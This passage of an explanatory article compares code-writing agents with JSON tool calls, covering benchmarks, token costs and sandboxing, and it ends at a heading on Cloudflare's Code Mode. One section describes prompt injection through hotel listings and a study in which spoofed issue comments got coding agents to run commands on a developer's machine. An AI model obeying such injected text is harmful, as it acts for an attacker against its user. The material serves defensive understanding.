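# Code actions versus structured tool calls in AI agents: capability gains and security costs

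## What are structured tool calls and code actions?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software. The model writes text that describes an action, such as looking up a price or sending an email. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. Agents write their actions in two main forms. In a structured tool call, the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, usually in JSON (a plain-text notation for labelled data), and the software checks the arguments against a declared format before running the tool. In a code action, the model writes a program, usually in Python, and the software executes it.

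Structured calls are the standard approach at OpenAI, Anthropic and many other providers, according to *Writing actions as code snippets or JSON blobs*, a lesson in an online course from Hugging Face, the company behind the smolagents agent library. Code actions came out of research in which models wrote Python to do arithmetic. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces the idea from those early systems, PAL and Program-of-Thoughts, to CodeAct, which applied it to agents' actions in general, and then to the OpenHands platform and designs published by Anthropic and the network company Cloudflare. One program can do the work of dozens of separate calls, but it can also do things that aren't on the agent's list of tools.

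### The agent loop

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024), which introduced CodeAct, describes the loop in terms of a user, an agent and an environment, which is whatever the agent acts on. At each turn the agent receives an observation, which is either a message from the user or the result of its last action. It may write a plan, and then it either replies to the user in ordinary language or acts on the environment.

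The loop for structured tool calls takes a few lines of code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the steps in its developer documentation. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The reply includes a label giving the reason the model stopped writing. If the label is "tool_use", the reply contains one or more tool calls, so the application runs them and sends a new request with the results. This repeats until the label is something else. The model never runs a tool itself, so every structured call requires a round trip between model and application.

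The model also keeps no memory from one request to the next. In Anthropic's worked example, the application keeps a running list of messages and sends the complete prior context with each request, where "context" means all the text the model reads before it replies. A long tool result that arrives early in a task is therefore sent again with every later request.

### Thirty hotels in JSON

Suppose a user gives an agent the identifiers of 30 hotels and asks it to compare their prices, convert them to euros and email her the cheapest. None of the hotels quotes in euros. The developer has supplied three tools: `get_hotel_price`, `convert_to_eur` and `send_email`. The declaration of the price tool could look like this, in the same layout that AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* has for a tool that finds a radio station's most popular song:

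```json
{
  "name": "get_hotel_price",
  "description": "Return one hotel's listing: name, price, currency, description.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "hotel_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The hotel's identifier, for example H07."
      }
    },
    "required": ["hotel_id"]
  }
}
```

The part under `input_schema` is the schema, the declared format for the arguments. To use the tool, the model writes the tool's name and an input that fits:

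```json
{ "name": "get_hotel_price", "input": { "hotel_id": "H07" } }
```

The interface attaches a unique identifier to each call, and the application returns the result under the same identifier so that the model can match results to calls, as Anthropic's *Build a tool using agent* shows. If the model leaves out the hotel's identifier, or writes a list where the schema requires a string, the software can reject the call before executing it. Anthropic notes in an engineering post that schemas define what is structurally valid but cannot express which combinations of arguments make sense or what conventions a service expects. For example, a schema for `send_email` can require a recipient, but it cannot distinguish the user's address from a stranger's unless the developer writes the permitted addresses into it.

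The task needs 61 calls: 30 to look up prices, 30 to convert them to euros and one to send the email. If the model makes one call per turn (one request to the model and its reply), the task takes 62 turns, including a final one to tell the user that it has finished. The model has to copy 30 prices and currencies from the listings into the conversion calls, then compare the 30 results itself and pick the lowest. It can make a mistake at any of these steps.

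Parallel calls greatly shorten the process. Anthropic's models, for instance, can put several independent calls into a single reply, and the application must then return all the results together in the next message. The agent can request all 30 prices in its first turn and all 30 conversions in its second, send the email in its third and report in its fourth. It cannot merge the price and conversion turns, because the model needs each price before it can write the matching conversion call. Parallel calls therefore help when a task has many independent steps, but much less when each step depends on the one before. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) attributes the weakness of JSON on long chains of calls to this extra model turn at each step.

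### The same task as a script

An agent that acts in code can write the whole job as one action:

```python
offers = []
for n in range(1, 31):
    hotel = get_hotel_price(f"H{n:02d}")
    euros = convert_to_eur(hotel["price"], hotel["currency"])
    offers.append((euros, hotel["name"]))

euros, name = min(offers)
send_email(to="user@example.com", subject="Cheapest hotel",
           body=f"{name}, {euros:.2f} euros")
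print(name, euros)
```

The loop repeats the two lookups for each hotel, the variable `hotel` carries each price into the conversion, and `min` compares the prices. These steps use control flow (loops and conditions) and data flow (passing one tool's output to another through variables), the two features that Wang and colleagues single out. They point out that with JSON, a developer has to build the same behavior into new tools in advance. A single tool called `email_cheapest_hotel` would reduce the structured version to two turns, but only if the developer had anticipated this request.

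The script also takes two turns, one to write it and one to report. The same 61 tool calls still run. What changes most is how much the model reads:

| Design | Model turns | Tool calls | Hotel listings in the model's context | Copies of a listing sent over the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, one call per turn | 62 | 61 | 30 | 1,395 |
| JSON, parallel calls | 4 | 61 | 30 | 90 |
| One script | 2 | 61 | 0 | 0 |

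The figures in the last column result from each request repeating the earlier ones. In the one-call-per-turn version, the model receives the first listing 61 times and the thirtieth 32 times, for a total of 1,395 across all 30 listings. If a listing is 500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read text and providers bill for it), that is about 700,000 tokens of input, against 45,000 with parallel calls. Providers can store repeated input and charge less for it, so the bill may grow more slowly than the token count. The script sends the model one line, the name and price it prints at the end.

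Anthropic's *编程式工具调用*, the Chinese edition of its guide to calling tools from code, gives a similar example in which an agent checks 20 employees' expenses against their budgets. Ordinary calls take 20 round trips and put thousands of expense lines in the context. A script can run all 20 queries, filter the results and return only the employees who went over budget, which reduces hundreds of kilobytes to a few lines.

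The script takes two turns at best. The model has to know in advance that a listing has fields named `price` and `currency`. If it guesses wrong, Python returns an error as an observation, and the model needs another turn to correct the script. A careful agent might use a turn to fetch and print one listing first. The script can also miss details, which the table doesn't show. If the cheapest price is for a bed in a dormitory, a script that looks only at prices will email that listing, though a model reading all 30 listings may notice the problem.

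### From fixed tools to free Python

Several designs fall between a short list of JSON tools and a program that can do anything Python can do. They differ in how much the model can do that the developer did not explicitly define.

An agent with fixed tools has the least freedom, because it can only call the tools its developer provides, in any order and with any arguments the schemas allow. The JSON version of the hotel agent can send a bad email, but it cannot delete a file.

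In programmatic tool calling, the model writes code mainly to call the developer's tools. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* tests a version in which software turns each tool's schema into a typed Python stub, a function header that states what arguments the tool takes, and the model writes a script that calls those stubs. Anthropic's version runs the script in a sandboxed container, a closed-off environment on a server. Whenever the script calls a tool function, execution pauses and the application receives an ordinary structured request with a tool name and arguments. The application returns the result, the script resumes without involving the model, and the model sees only the final output. In the hotel example, the application would still answer 61 requests and could inspect or refuse each one, including the email.

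CodeAct goes further because the model writes general Python, so it can load existing software packages as well as call tools. Wang and colleagues show their agent downloading a table of data, training a statistical model on it and plotting the result with standard libraries and no purpose-built tools. They report success rates up to about 20 percentage points higher than with JSON or plain-text actions. A hotel agent of this kind could fetch exchange rates or attach a price chart to the email, even if no developer had built a tool for either.

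Hugging Face's smolagents library includes both designs. Its reference documentation lists a `CodeAgent`, which writes its tool calls in Python and is the default, and a `ToolCallingAgent`, which writes them in JSON. Smolagents uses "code agent" to mean an agent that writes its own actions in code, whatever the task, so an agent that books hotels can be a code agent even if the user doesn't want any software written.

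Code actions can also be mistaken for structured tool calls. Many agents that write software use structured calls, and one of their tools is a shell, the command line through which a person or program controls a computer. The schema for a shell tool may have a single argument, a string named `command`. Any string passes the check, including one that contains a whole program, such as the hotel script above. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, for example, Claude writes a Python file with one tool and runs it with another, using a command in Bash, a common shell. Both actions are formatted as structured calls, but the agent is acting in code, so it makes sense to treat it as a code agent when assessing its capabilities and risks.

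The notation an agent uses for its actions is a poor guide to what it can do. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had models write each action as a single Python function call, which does no more than the equivalent JSON. How the software handles the model's text is a better guide. If the software looks up a name in a table of permitted tools, the agent can use only the tools the developer listed, but if it passes the text to an interpreter, the agent's limits depend on what that interpreter can reach.

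### The attacker, and the terms for containment

The host process is the running program that contains the agent software, with its files, its secrets (such as the password for the email service) and its network access. Code that an interpreter runs inside this process gains ambient authority, which is whatever the code can do because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it that power. The hotel script needs only three functions, but if the software executes it with ordinary Python in the host process, it could also read any file that the process can read.

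This matters more because the model writes the script after reading other people's text, and models do not reliably separate the material they are processing from the instructions they should follow. Prompt injection exploits this: someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In the hotel task, the obvious place to hide them is a listing's free-text description, which the hotel's owner writes.

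The attacker throughout is someone in that owner's position, who controls some of the text the agent reads but has no account on the machine it runs on, cannot alter the agent's software and did not train the model. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the safety guide for an earlier version of smolagents, also lists risks such as a plain mistake by the model, or a model that someone tampered with before the developer obtained it. Some of the same defences apply to those risks, but neither requires an attacker who works through text alone. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows that someone who can only post comments on a software project's issue page could get three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to run commands on a developer's computer, by making a stranger's comment appear to come from one of the project's maintainers.

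Developers contain model-written code in two main ways. A restricted interpreter is software inside the host process that runs only a permitted subset of Python. The one in smolagents runs the code one operation at a time and refuses to load any module missing from an import allowlist, the list of Python modules the agent's code may use. An isolated sandbox is an execution environment that the operating system, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) or a language runtime separates from the host process. Code that gets past a restricted interpreter's rules is already in the host process and can reach its files and secrets, whereas code in an isolated sandbox can reach only what the developer put inside and whatever the sandbox's outside connections give access to. In its guide for smolagents 1.13.0, Hugging Face states that `CodeAgent` runs its code in the user's own environment by default,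 behind the restricted interpreter, and advises cautious users to choose a remote sandbox.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, classifies this danger as unexpected code execution (ASI05), the fifth entry in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on December 9, 2025. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, gives OWASP's short definition from a release candidate as "unsafe code generation, agent deserialization, or shell execution" triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. (Deserialization means rebuilding a program's objects from stored data, which in some formats can itself run code.) The word "unexpected" matters because a code agent runs model-written programs by design. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures that uses OWASP's codes, assigns ASI05 only where the execution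 "reaches a path that should not have been executable". By that rule, the hotel script is operating normally when it fetches prices, but its execution counts as an incident if text in a listing leads it to run commands on the host.

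## Do agents finish more tasks when they act in code?

Developers who let an agent run its own programs accept more risk in the hope that it will finish more tasks. Researchers have tested this since 2024, with mixed results. Code helps most when a task requires combining data from many tool calls. It makes little difference to simple requests, and it can lower the success rate if the model writes faulty scripts or doesn't know what the tools return.

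### CodeAct and its 82 tasks

Wang and colleagues, who introduced CodeAct, gave four reasons why code should work better than JSON. Two of them, control and data flow and ready-made packages, were described earlier. The third is that models are trained on a great deal of code, whereas developers have to collect special examples for any particular JSON format. The fourth is that when a script fails, Python returns an error message that the model can use to correct it.

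Wang and colleagues measured the effects of familiarity and of loops and variables separately, with 17 models. To test familiarity, they used API-Bank, an existing set of tool-use problems, and had the models write exactly one call per problem, as a Python function call, a JSON object or a line of text in a fixed format. A single call doesn't need loops or variables, so any difference should come from how well the model knows the format. For most models, Python did as well as the other formats or better. JSON was the weakest format for open-source models but did reasonably well with commercial ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies had trained their models specifically on JSON tool calls.

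To test loops and variables, they wrote M3ToolEval, a set of 82 tasks in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. A task typically requires several calls to several tools. In each of at most ten turns, the model could either take an action or propose an answer, which had to match the correct one exactly. The best model, a preview version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks in code, 52.4% in JSON and 53.7% in plain text. It also needed fewer turns, averaging 5.5 in code and 7.6 in JSON.

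Other models did worse in code. Claude Instant 1 solved 20.7% of the tasks in code (17 tasks) and 31.7% in JSON (26 tasks). Wang and colleagues report that code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but that count includes two ties, one of them for a model that solved nothing in any format. None of the eight open-source models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, so the best format often led by only one or two tasks.

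The limit of ten turns probably widened the gap. In this comparison, an agent using JSON needed a separate action for every input, so the hotel task from the previous section would have taken it 62 turns and failed however good the model was. With the parallel calls that current models can make, the same task takes four turns. Some of CodeAct's advantage on long tasks may therefore come from a restriction that developers no longer face.

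The models in the experiment date from 2023 or earlier, but the results still influenced the tools developers use. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* lists Hugging Face's smolagents, released in 2024, among the frameworks that put the idea into production.

### Fourteen newer models

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, by Patel and three colleagues at PwC, compares the two designs on 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models released between November 2024 and July 2026. The test is a 309-entry sample of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, version 4 (BFCL v4). Each entry contains a request, some available functions and the correct calls. A model gets credit for an entry only if it makes every required call with the right arguments.

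In the JSON condition, the models used the ordinary tool-calling interface. In the code condition, they wrote one script that called the tools through typed Python stubs, and the software ran the script and ended the attempt.

Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The largest gains were 10.6 percentage points, for GPT-5.6 Sol (72.2% to 82.8%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (73.5% to 84.1%). The five Claude models gained between 0 and 6.5 points. The average over all 14 models was still slightly lower for code, at 77.0% against 78.6% for JSON.

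Three OpenAI models caused the difference. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% in JSON to 55.0% in code, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. All three tended to write the characters `\n` where the script needed an actual line break. When they did, Python rejected any script longer than one line. The other 11 models averaged 82.3% in code and 78.0% in JSON.

Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, since older GPT models fail and newer ones do not. The release dates only partly support this. GPT-5.4 mini fails, but it came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which do not. The three models that fail also don't fail consistently. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini got every entry right in a separate test of parallel calls in code, and GPT-4o scored 86.5% on chains of calls, which usually take several lines.

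The test's design also made the mistake more damaging than it would be in a working agent. The attempt ended after one script, so a model whose script failed never saw the error message and had no chance to fix it. Wang and colleagues had counted those messages among the main advantages of code. A misplaced line break might take one extra turn to fix in an ordinary agent loop, but here it made the whole entry fail.

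### What tools that echo their arguments can show

Each tool in the PwC test only returns the arguments it received, so a weather tool called with "Paris" would return "Paris". The test therefore measures whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer to tasks in which one call depends on what another returns.

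The hotel task is one of these. If `get_hotel_price("H07")` returned only the identifier H07, the script would fail on the next line, where it looks up the price. To complete a chain of calls in this test, a model has to work out the missing value itself. In one example, the task is to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and then the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. The model's script calls the circumference tool, ignores the result, calculates 2 × π × 7 in Python and passes the answer to the second tool. The model gets credit for a chain although no data passed from the first tool to the second.

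This may favor code for a reason that has little to do with tool use. A script can calculate 2 × π × 7 exactly, whereas a model writing JSON has to work it out without an interpreter, so some of the difference on chains could come from arithmetic. The paper reports a related problem with questions that asked for totals or rankings. Several models answered questions such as which three countries have the largest populations from memory, without calling the tools. The paper's accuracy figures exclude those questions.

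The PwC team also ran three smaller tests. One used chains of 2 to 20 calls, another used batches of 7 to 48 independent calls, and a third hid the relevant functions among irrelevant ones, for a total of 128. The table averages the published scores over all 14 models:

| Test | Entries | JSON | Code | Models better / equal / worse in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 10 / 1 / 3 |
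| Chains of calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 6 / 1 / 7 |
| Independent calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 3 / 10 / 1 |
| 128 functions | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 4 / 2 / 8 |

On chains, four of the eight models did worse in code than in JSON, although Patel and colleagues write that code matches or beats JSON for all five Claude models and all three GPT-5.6 models in every smaller test. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.5% to 73.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 96.2% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each dropped by one entry.

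The paper also presents code as the more robust design when the model has to search through many functions, but JSON still scored higher with all 128 functions present. Adding the irrelevant functions raised the average score for code by 5.5 points, from 72.6%, and lowered the average for JSON by 2.3 points, from 83.6%. The authors suggest that the longer list helped some models identify the right function. That is an odd benefit to get from irrelevant functions, and it may not recur in other tests.

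Each of the smaller tests has only 31 to 52 entries, so the margin of error for a single model is often around 10 points. The paper advises relying on patterns across models, and the clearest is that 11 of 14 models did at least as well in code on the main sample. The experiments ran the scripts in an ordinary shell subprocess and did not measure security, so it is unknown whether a more restrictive environment would lower the scores.

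### Coding agents that can already run code

Agents that write software usually have a shell and structured tools for reading, searching and editing files. In the 2026 workshop paper *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell removed the structured tools to see whether the agents could still manage with code alone.

Earlier results were mixed. SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, solved 10.7 percentage points more problems with purpose-built tools than with a plain shell on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A later agent, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of code and uses only a shell, but it solved more than 74% of a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Stronger models may have less need for purpose-built tools.

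Yang, Yu and Desell tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked in three setups: with its usual tools, with a shell and some read-only tools, and with a single tool that runs Python or shell code. In each setup, the agents made three attempts at each of 100 SWE-bench problems and 93 computing tasks, such as processing data or training a model.

The agents solved mostly the same problems whether or not they had the structured tools. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points between setups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On 74% to 95% of the tasks, depending on the agent and the type of task, all nine attempts had the same outcome.

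The costs differed more. With code only, computing tasks in Claude Code cost 24.6% less than in the cheapest other setup, and bug fixes in Codex cost 19.9% less. Codex combined several lookups in one script, which cut its tool calls from 22.9 to 17.1 per run. Its scripts also returned less unnecessary text, and the 99th-percentile result length fell from about 40,000 characters to 17,000.

Bug fixes with Claude Code cost 14.4% more when it could act only through code, although the difference could be due to chance. It normally edits files with a tool that replaces one piece of text with another. With code only, it had to write a Python script for each change, and its output grew by 40%. The extra cost was 4.1% on bugs that all three setups solved, so most of the increase came from long attempts that eventually failed.

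Every setup in this experiment could run code, including the one with the usual tools, so the experiment does not compare JSON against code. It shows that structured tools add little to the success of a coding agent that already has an interpreter, but not whether an interpreter would help an agent that has only JSON tools.

### Tools that return data

Three studies from 2026 more closely resemble the hotel task because their tools return information that the agent has to use. Two use tools from simulated services, and the third uses real tools.

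*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tests agents in a simulated company with 42 tools for things like billing, calendars, inventory and support. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In a typical task, the agent must follow a chain of lookups, total figures from logs and invoices, or change a record if some condition holds. A program then checks the company's state to see whether the agent succeeded. Rai fixed the main analysis in advance and ran it on 119 tasks set aside for the purpose.

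One agent read the descriptions of all 42 tools and made JSON calls. The other searched for tools, read them as Python functions and wrote scripts, of which it could run up to three per task. Rai also tested the code agent with and without a short description of what each tool returns, such as whether the result is a list and which fields it contains:

| Model | JSON | Code, return values described | Code, return values not described |
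|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With descriptions, code raised the success rate for all three models, although Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could be due to chance. The agents also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens. Without descriptions, two of the three models did much worse in code than in JSON.

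A model using JSON can do without these descriptions because it reads each result before writing the next call. A script, like the one for the hotels, has to name a result's fields before the model has seen the result. The agents in this study could have used one of their three attempts to print and inspect a result, but Gemma and Nemotron still lost 23 and 40 points. Comparisons that leave out this information may therefore measure how well the tools are documented more than how well the models write code.

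Part of the difference between JSON and code arose because the JSON agent had to read 42 tool descriptions on every turn. Rai also compared two agents that received the same short list of tools, chosen by a smaller model. Code still scored higher, with 98.3% against 82.4% for Qwen, 93.3% against 86.6% for Gemma and 67.2% against 56.3% for Nemotron. This code agent could switch to JSON if its scripts failed, which it did in 13.4% of runs with Nemotron and rarely or never with the other models.

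The 119 tasks are variations on only 21 templates. When Rai allowed for this in the second comparison, only Qwen's advantage remained statistically significant, on a score that combines success, tokens and time. All the tools were simulated and returned results instantly. Rai wrote the return descriptions by hand after seeing results on development tasks, so real documentation might help less.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a video game, a music service and a meeting app made by the Chinese company Tencent. Each of its 323 tasks requires the agent to make a change, such as adding certain songs to a playlist, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. With ordinary tool calls, the best of 11 models, Kimi K3, scored 73.8% on average. Even the strongest models scored below 60% on a stricter measure of consistent success over three attempts. Adding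 code execution improved accuracy, but consistency remained below 70%.

The benchmark's design favors code. A model that could run programs and see the whole database wrote the tasks, and Zheng and colleagues wanted tasks that required more computation than any single tool could perform. Of the 323 tasks, 159 involve counting, ranking or other calculations, and 197 require the agent to collect a complete set of records before acting. The results are good evidence that code helps with such tasks, but weaker evidence that it helps with the requests people make most often, which may need only one or two tool calls.

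*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 34 tasks that involved one, two or three real MCP servers, including ones for Wikipedia, Reddit, unit conversion and scientific computing. Three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results. JSON and code scored similarly in most configurations, though code did slightly better on some tasks with one server and worse on some with three. The code agents used fewer tokens and turns, and less time on average.

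GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of the three models that did much worse in code in the PwC test, did about as well in code as in JSON here, possibly because these agents could read an error message, rewrite the script and run it again. The tasks and prompts also differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with the idea that allowing only one attempt makes code look worse than it is.

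The study's models are older than most of those in the PwC test, and it used a language model to judge whether tasks were complete, which is less reliable than checking a database. The JSON agent also made independent calls one after another, so code would probably save less time and fewer turns against an agent that makes parallel calls.

### Which tasks gain

When a task takes only one call, such as looking up a hotel's price, an agent has no reason to write a script, and the two designs do about equally well. On the simplest requests in BFCL v4, the 14 models in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* averaged 86.1% in JSON and 89.5% in code. On simple requests taken from real users, they averaged 76.6% in JSON and 76.3% in code.

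Most models can also handle many independent calls in JSON, but some fail as the number grows. With 7 to 48 calls, ten of the 14 models made every call correctly in both formats. GPT-5 scored 71.9% overall in JSON against 96.9% in code, and its JSON accuracy declined once a task needed more than 13 calls. Patel and colleagues then increased the number of calls for Claude Sonnet 5. In JSON it made all of them up to 70, but its score fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. In code it still made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made 100 calls correctly in JSON, so the limit depends on the model.

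By this measure, most current models can handle 30 hotels in either format. But the test checks only whether the model makes the calls, not whether it can copy 30 prices into conversion calls or find the lowest of 30 results. A script has the advantage in those steps, and Python, for example, always picks the minimum of 30 numbers correctly.

The number of calls also affects token use. In the same test, code used more tokens than JSON below about 26 calls, because the model had to read extra instructions for writing scripts. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 tokens and code used 3,535. But the tools returned almost nothing. For a hotel search with long listings, code would probably start using fewer tokens than JSON after far fewer calls, since it keeps the listings out of the model's context.

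Code should suit chains of dependent calls better, because a JSON agent needs another turn for each step. Patel and colleagues report that code was 18.8 points more accurate on chains of 12 or more calls. That figure comes from very few examples, since only ten of the 52 chains have 13 or more calls, and they don't break the scores down by length in any table. Over all 52 chains, two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both scored 80.8% with JSON, and scored 96.2% and 94.2% respectively with code. Others already scored above 90% with JSON and had little room to improve.

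The gain in speed on chains was more consistent. Thirteen of the 14 models finished faster in code, taking between 32% and 96% of the time they needed with JSON. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long because it reasoned at length before writing its script. Code also used 1.5 times as many input tokens on chains, so faster runs weren't always cheaper.

The case for code is strongest in tasks that involve collecting a lot of data and calculating something from it. Rai's simulated company and E-Bench both contain many such tasks, and agents with code did better in both. A large tool collection can add to the advantage. In Rai's small test with Qwen and 2,000 tools, the JSON agent couldn't start because the tool descriptions alone exceeded the model's context. The code agent looked up the tools it needed and solved nine of ten tasks. An agent that searches for tools and then calls them in JSON would avoid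 some of this problem, so not all of this gain comes from code.

JSON tool calls have an advantage when the agent can't plan the steps ahead of time. Felendler and colleagues found that they suited tasks such as judging which search results are relevant, or summarizing material from Wikipedia and Reddit over several rounds. A model making one call at a time can change its approach after each result, while a script has to state in advance when to stop and what to do in each case. In some tasks with three servers, code agents failed because their scripts left out a condition, while JSON agents could notice the problem and recover.

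Many tasks combine both kinds of work. The hotel agent could use code to find the five cheapest listings and print their descriptions, then read them before choosing one, to avoid emailing the user a listing for a dormitory bed. This takes an extra turn and puts five listings in the model's context instead of 30.

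## What do tool platforms save by letting models write code?

The hotel agent has three tools, but an agent at a large company may have hundreds, covering email, billing, customer records and code. Most software for connecting agents to tools puts every tool's name, description and schema into the model's context with every request, whether or not the task needs them. The results of the calls then enter the same context. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) describes the context used by tool descriptions as a widely discussed problem and the context used by passing results from one tool to the next as a more subtle one.

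Anthropic and Cloudflare sell platforms on which the model writes code to avoid this overhead, and both report large savings. Some of their own figures cover only the tool descriptions, and others describe a single example.

### What a large catalogue costs

Tool definitions vary a lot in length. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes five MCP servers, including those for GitHub and Slack, whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 per tool. Cloudflare's estimate for its own service works out to about 470 per tool, and a company library described below uses only 77.

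If the hotel agent works for a company with 400 tools and each definition takes 500 tokens, the definitions would fill 200,000 tokens before the model reads the user's request. They would fill about 31,000 at 77 tokens per tool and 380,000 at 950.

The table applies the 500-token assumption to the hotel task, with listings of 500 tokens each as before. It also assumes that a search returns only the three definitions the task needs, and that describing a search tool takes 500 tokens, or 1,000 with a code tool. It leaves out the text the model writes and other small items.

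| Design | Model turns | Tokens of tool definitions | Tokens of hotel listings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All definitions loaded, parallel JSON calls | 4 | 800,000 | 45,000 | 845,000 |
| All definitions loaded, one script | 2 | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Tool search, then parallel JSON calls | 5 | 8,500 | 45,000 | 53,500 |
| Tool search, then one script | 3 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |

A script alone halves the total because it takes two turns instead of four, but the model still reads all 400 definitions on each turn. Searching for tools saves much more and doesn't require the model to write code. Once the agent can search, the script mainly helps by keeping the 30 listings out of the context.

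Providers charge less for repeated input, so the bill would differ less than the token counts. But the tool definitions still take up space, and a model with a 200,000-token context window couldn't start the task with all of them loaded.

Developers often respond by offering fewer tools. Mastouri and colleagues studied 116 official MCP servers and found that the median server covers only 19% of the operations its underlying service supports (cited in a paper by Dunkel, discussed below).

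### Searching without code

Anthropic released a tool search feature in November 2025. The developer marks most tools as deferred, so the model's context initially contains only a search tool and perhaps a few tools it uses constantly. When the model searches for "github", for example, the matching tool definitions enter its context, and it calls those tools in JSON as usual.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, the context used before any work begins drops from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, although these figures give 89%. It also reports that accuracy on its internal tests with large tool collections rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't describe the tests in detail, but the result suggests that irrelevant definitions can lead a model to choose the wrong tool as well as cost money.

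Search can return more than the agent needs. In an example from AI Engineer's (2026) account of a conference talk by Cloudflare's Matt Carey, about 2,100 tokens of definitions enter the context, but only about 500 belong to the tool the agent uses. The total is still small compared with a full catalogue.

### Anthropic's two designs

Anthropic first proposed combining code with MCP earlier in November 2025. In that design, the developer's software creates a small TypeScript file for each tool and groups the files into folders by server. The agent lists the folders, opens the files for the tools it needs, and writes a program that calls those tools. The definitions of the other tools never enter its context.

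Anthropic gives the example of a request to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce. With ordinary calls, the model reads the transcript as the result of the first call and then has to write it out as an argument of the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might miscopy the transcript. A program can instead pass the transcript from one call to the other in a variable.

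According to Anthropic, loading only the tool definitions needed for a task that uses Google Drive and Salesforce cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, "a time and cost saving of 98.7%". These figures are an illustration, not test results. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tools, divide the 150,000 tokens between definitions and results, or report whether agents completed the task more often. Time also wouldn't fall by 98.7%, because the agent still has to wait for those services. Anthropic acknowledges that developers would need to provide sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

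Programmatic tool calling, which Anthropic released in beta later that month, instead returns the script's tool calls to the developer's application as structured requests, as in the earlier hotel example. The developer marks which tools code may call, and each request is labeled as coming from code. The hotel script can issue all 30 price lookups at once, and the application can answer them in one message.

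The feature deals with large results and leaves large catalogues to tool search. Anthropic recommends them for those two separate problems and suggests that developers combine them if they have both. Its published measurements of programmatic tool calling are much more modest than 98.7%:

| Workload | Tokens or cost with programmatic calling | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks (2025) | 37% fewer tokens (43,588 to 27,297) | Not stated for the same tasks |
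| Web research, on two benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
| Project management with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens | Unchanged |
| Simulated airline, retail and telecom service | About 8% higher cost | Unchanged |
| Customers' requests with 10 to 49 tools | Typically 20–40% fewer tokens | Not reported |

The last four rows come from *Programmatic tool calling*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, as it stood in late 2026. The customer service tasks cost more because Claude had to write a script even though each turn involved only one or two sequential calls, which left little to combine. This fits the PwC experiment, in which code used fewer tokens only above about 26 calls.

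Anthropic doesn't name the model in its project management and customer service tests or say how many tasks they included. The project management figure counts only input tokens, but writing a script adds output tokens, which usually cost more. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it estimated what customers' requests would have used without the feature. Developers probably turn it on for tasks that suit it, so the savings on other tasks might be smaller.

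In late 2026, the feature is available for Claude models from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but not for Haiku 4.5. Scripts cannot call tools that come through Anthropic's MCP connector, even though Anthropic first presented the idea as a way to use MCP more efficiently. To make those tools callable from scripts, a developer would have to connect to the MCP server separately and declare them as custom tools. The feature also doesn't support tools in strict mode, which forces the model's arguments to match the schema.

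### Cloudflare's Code Mode

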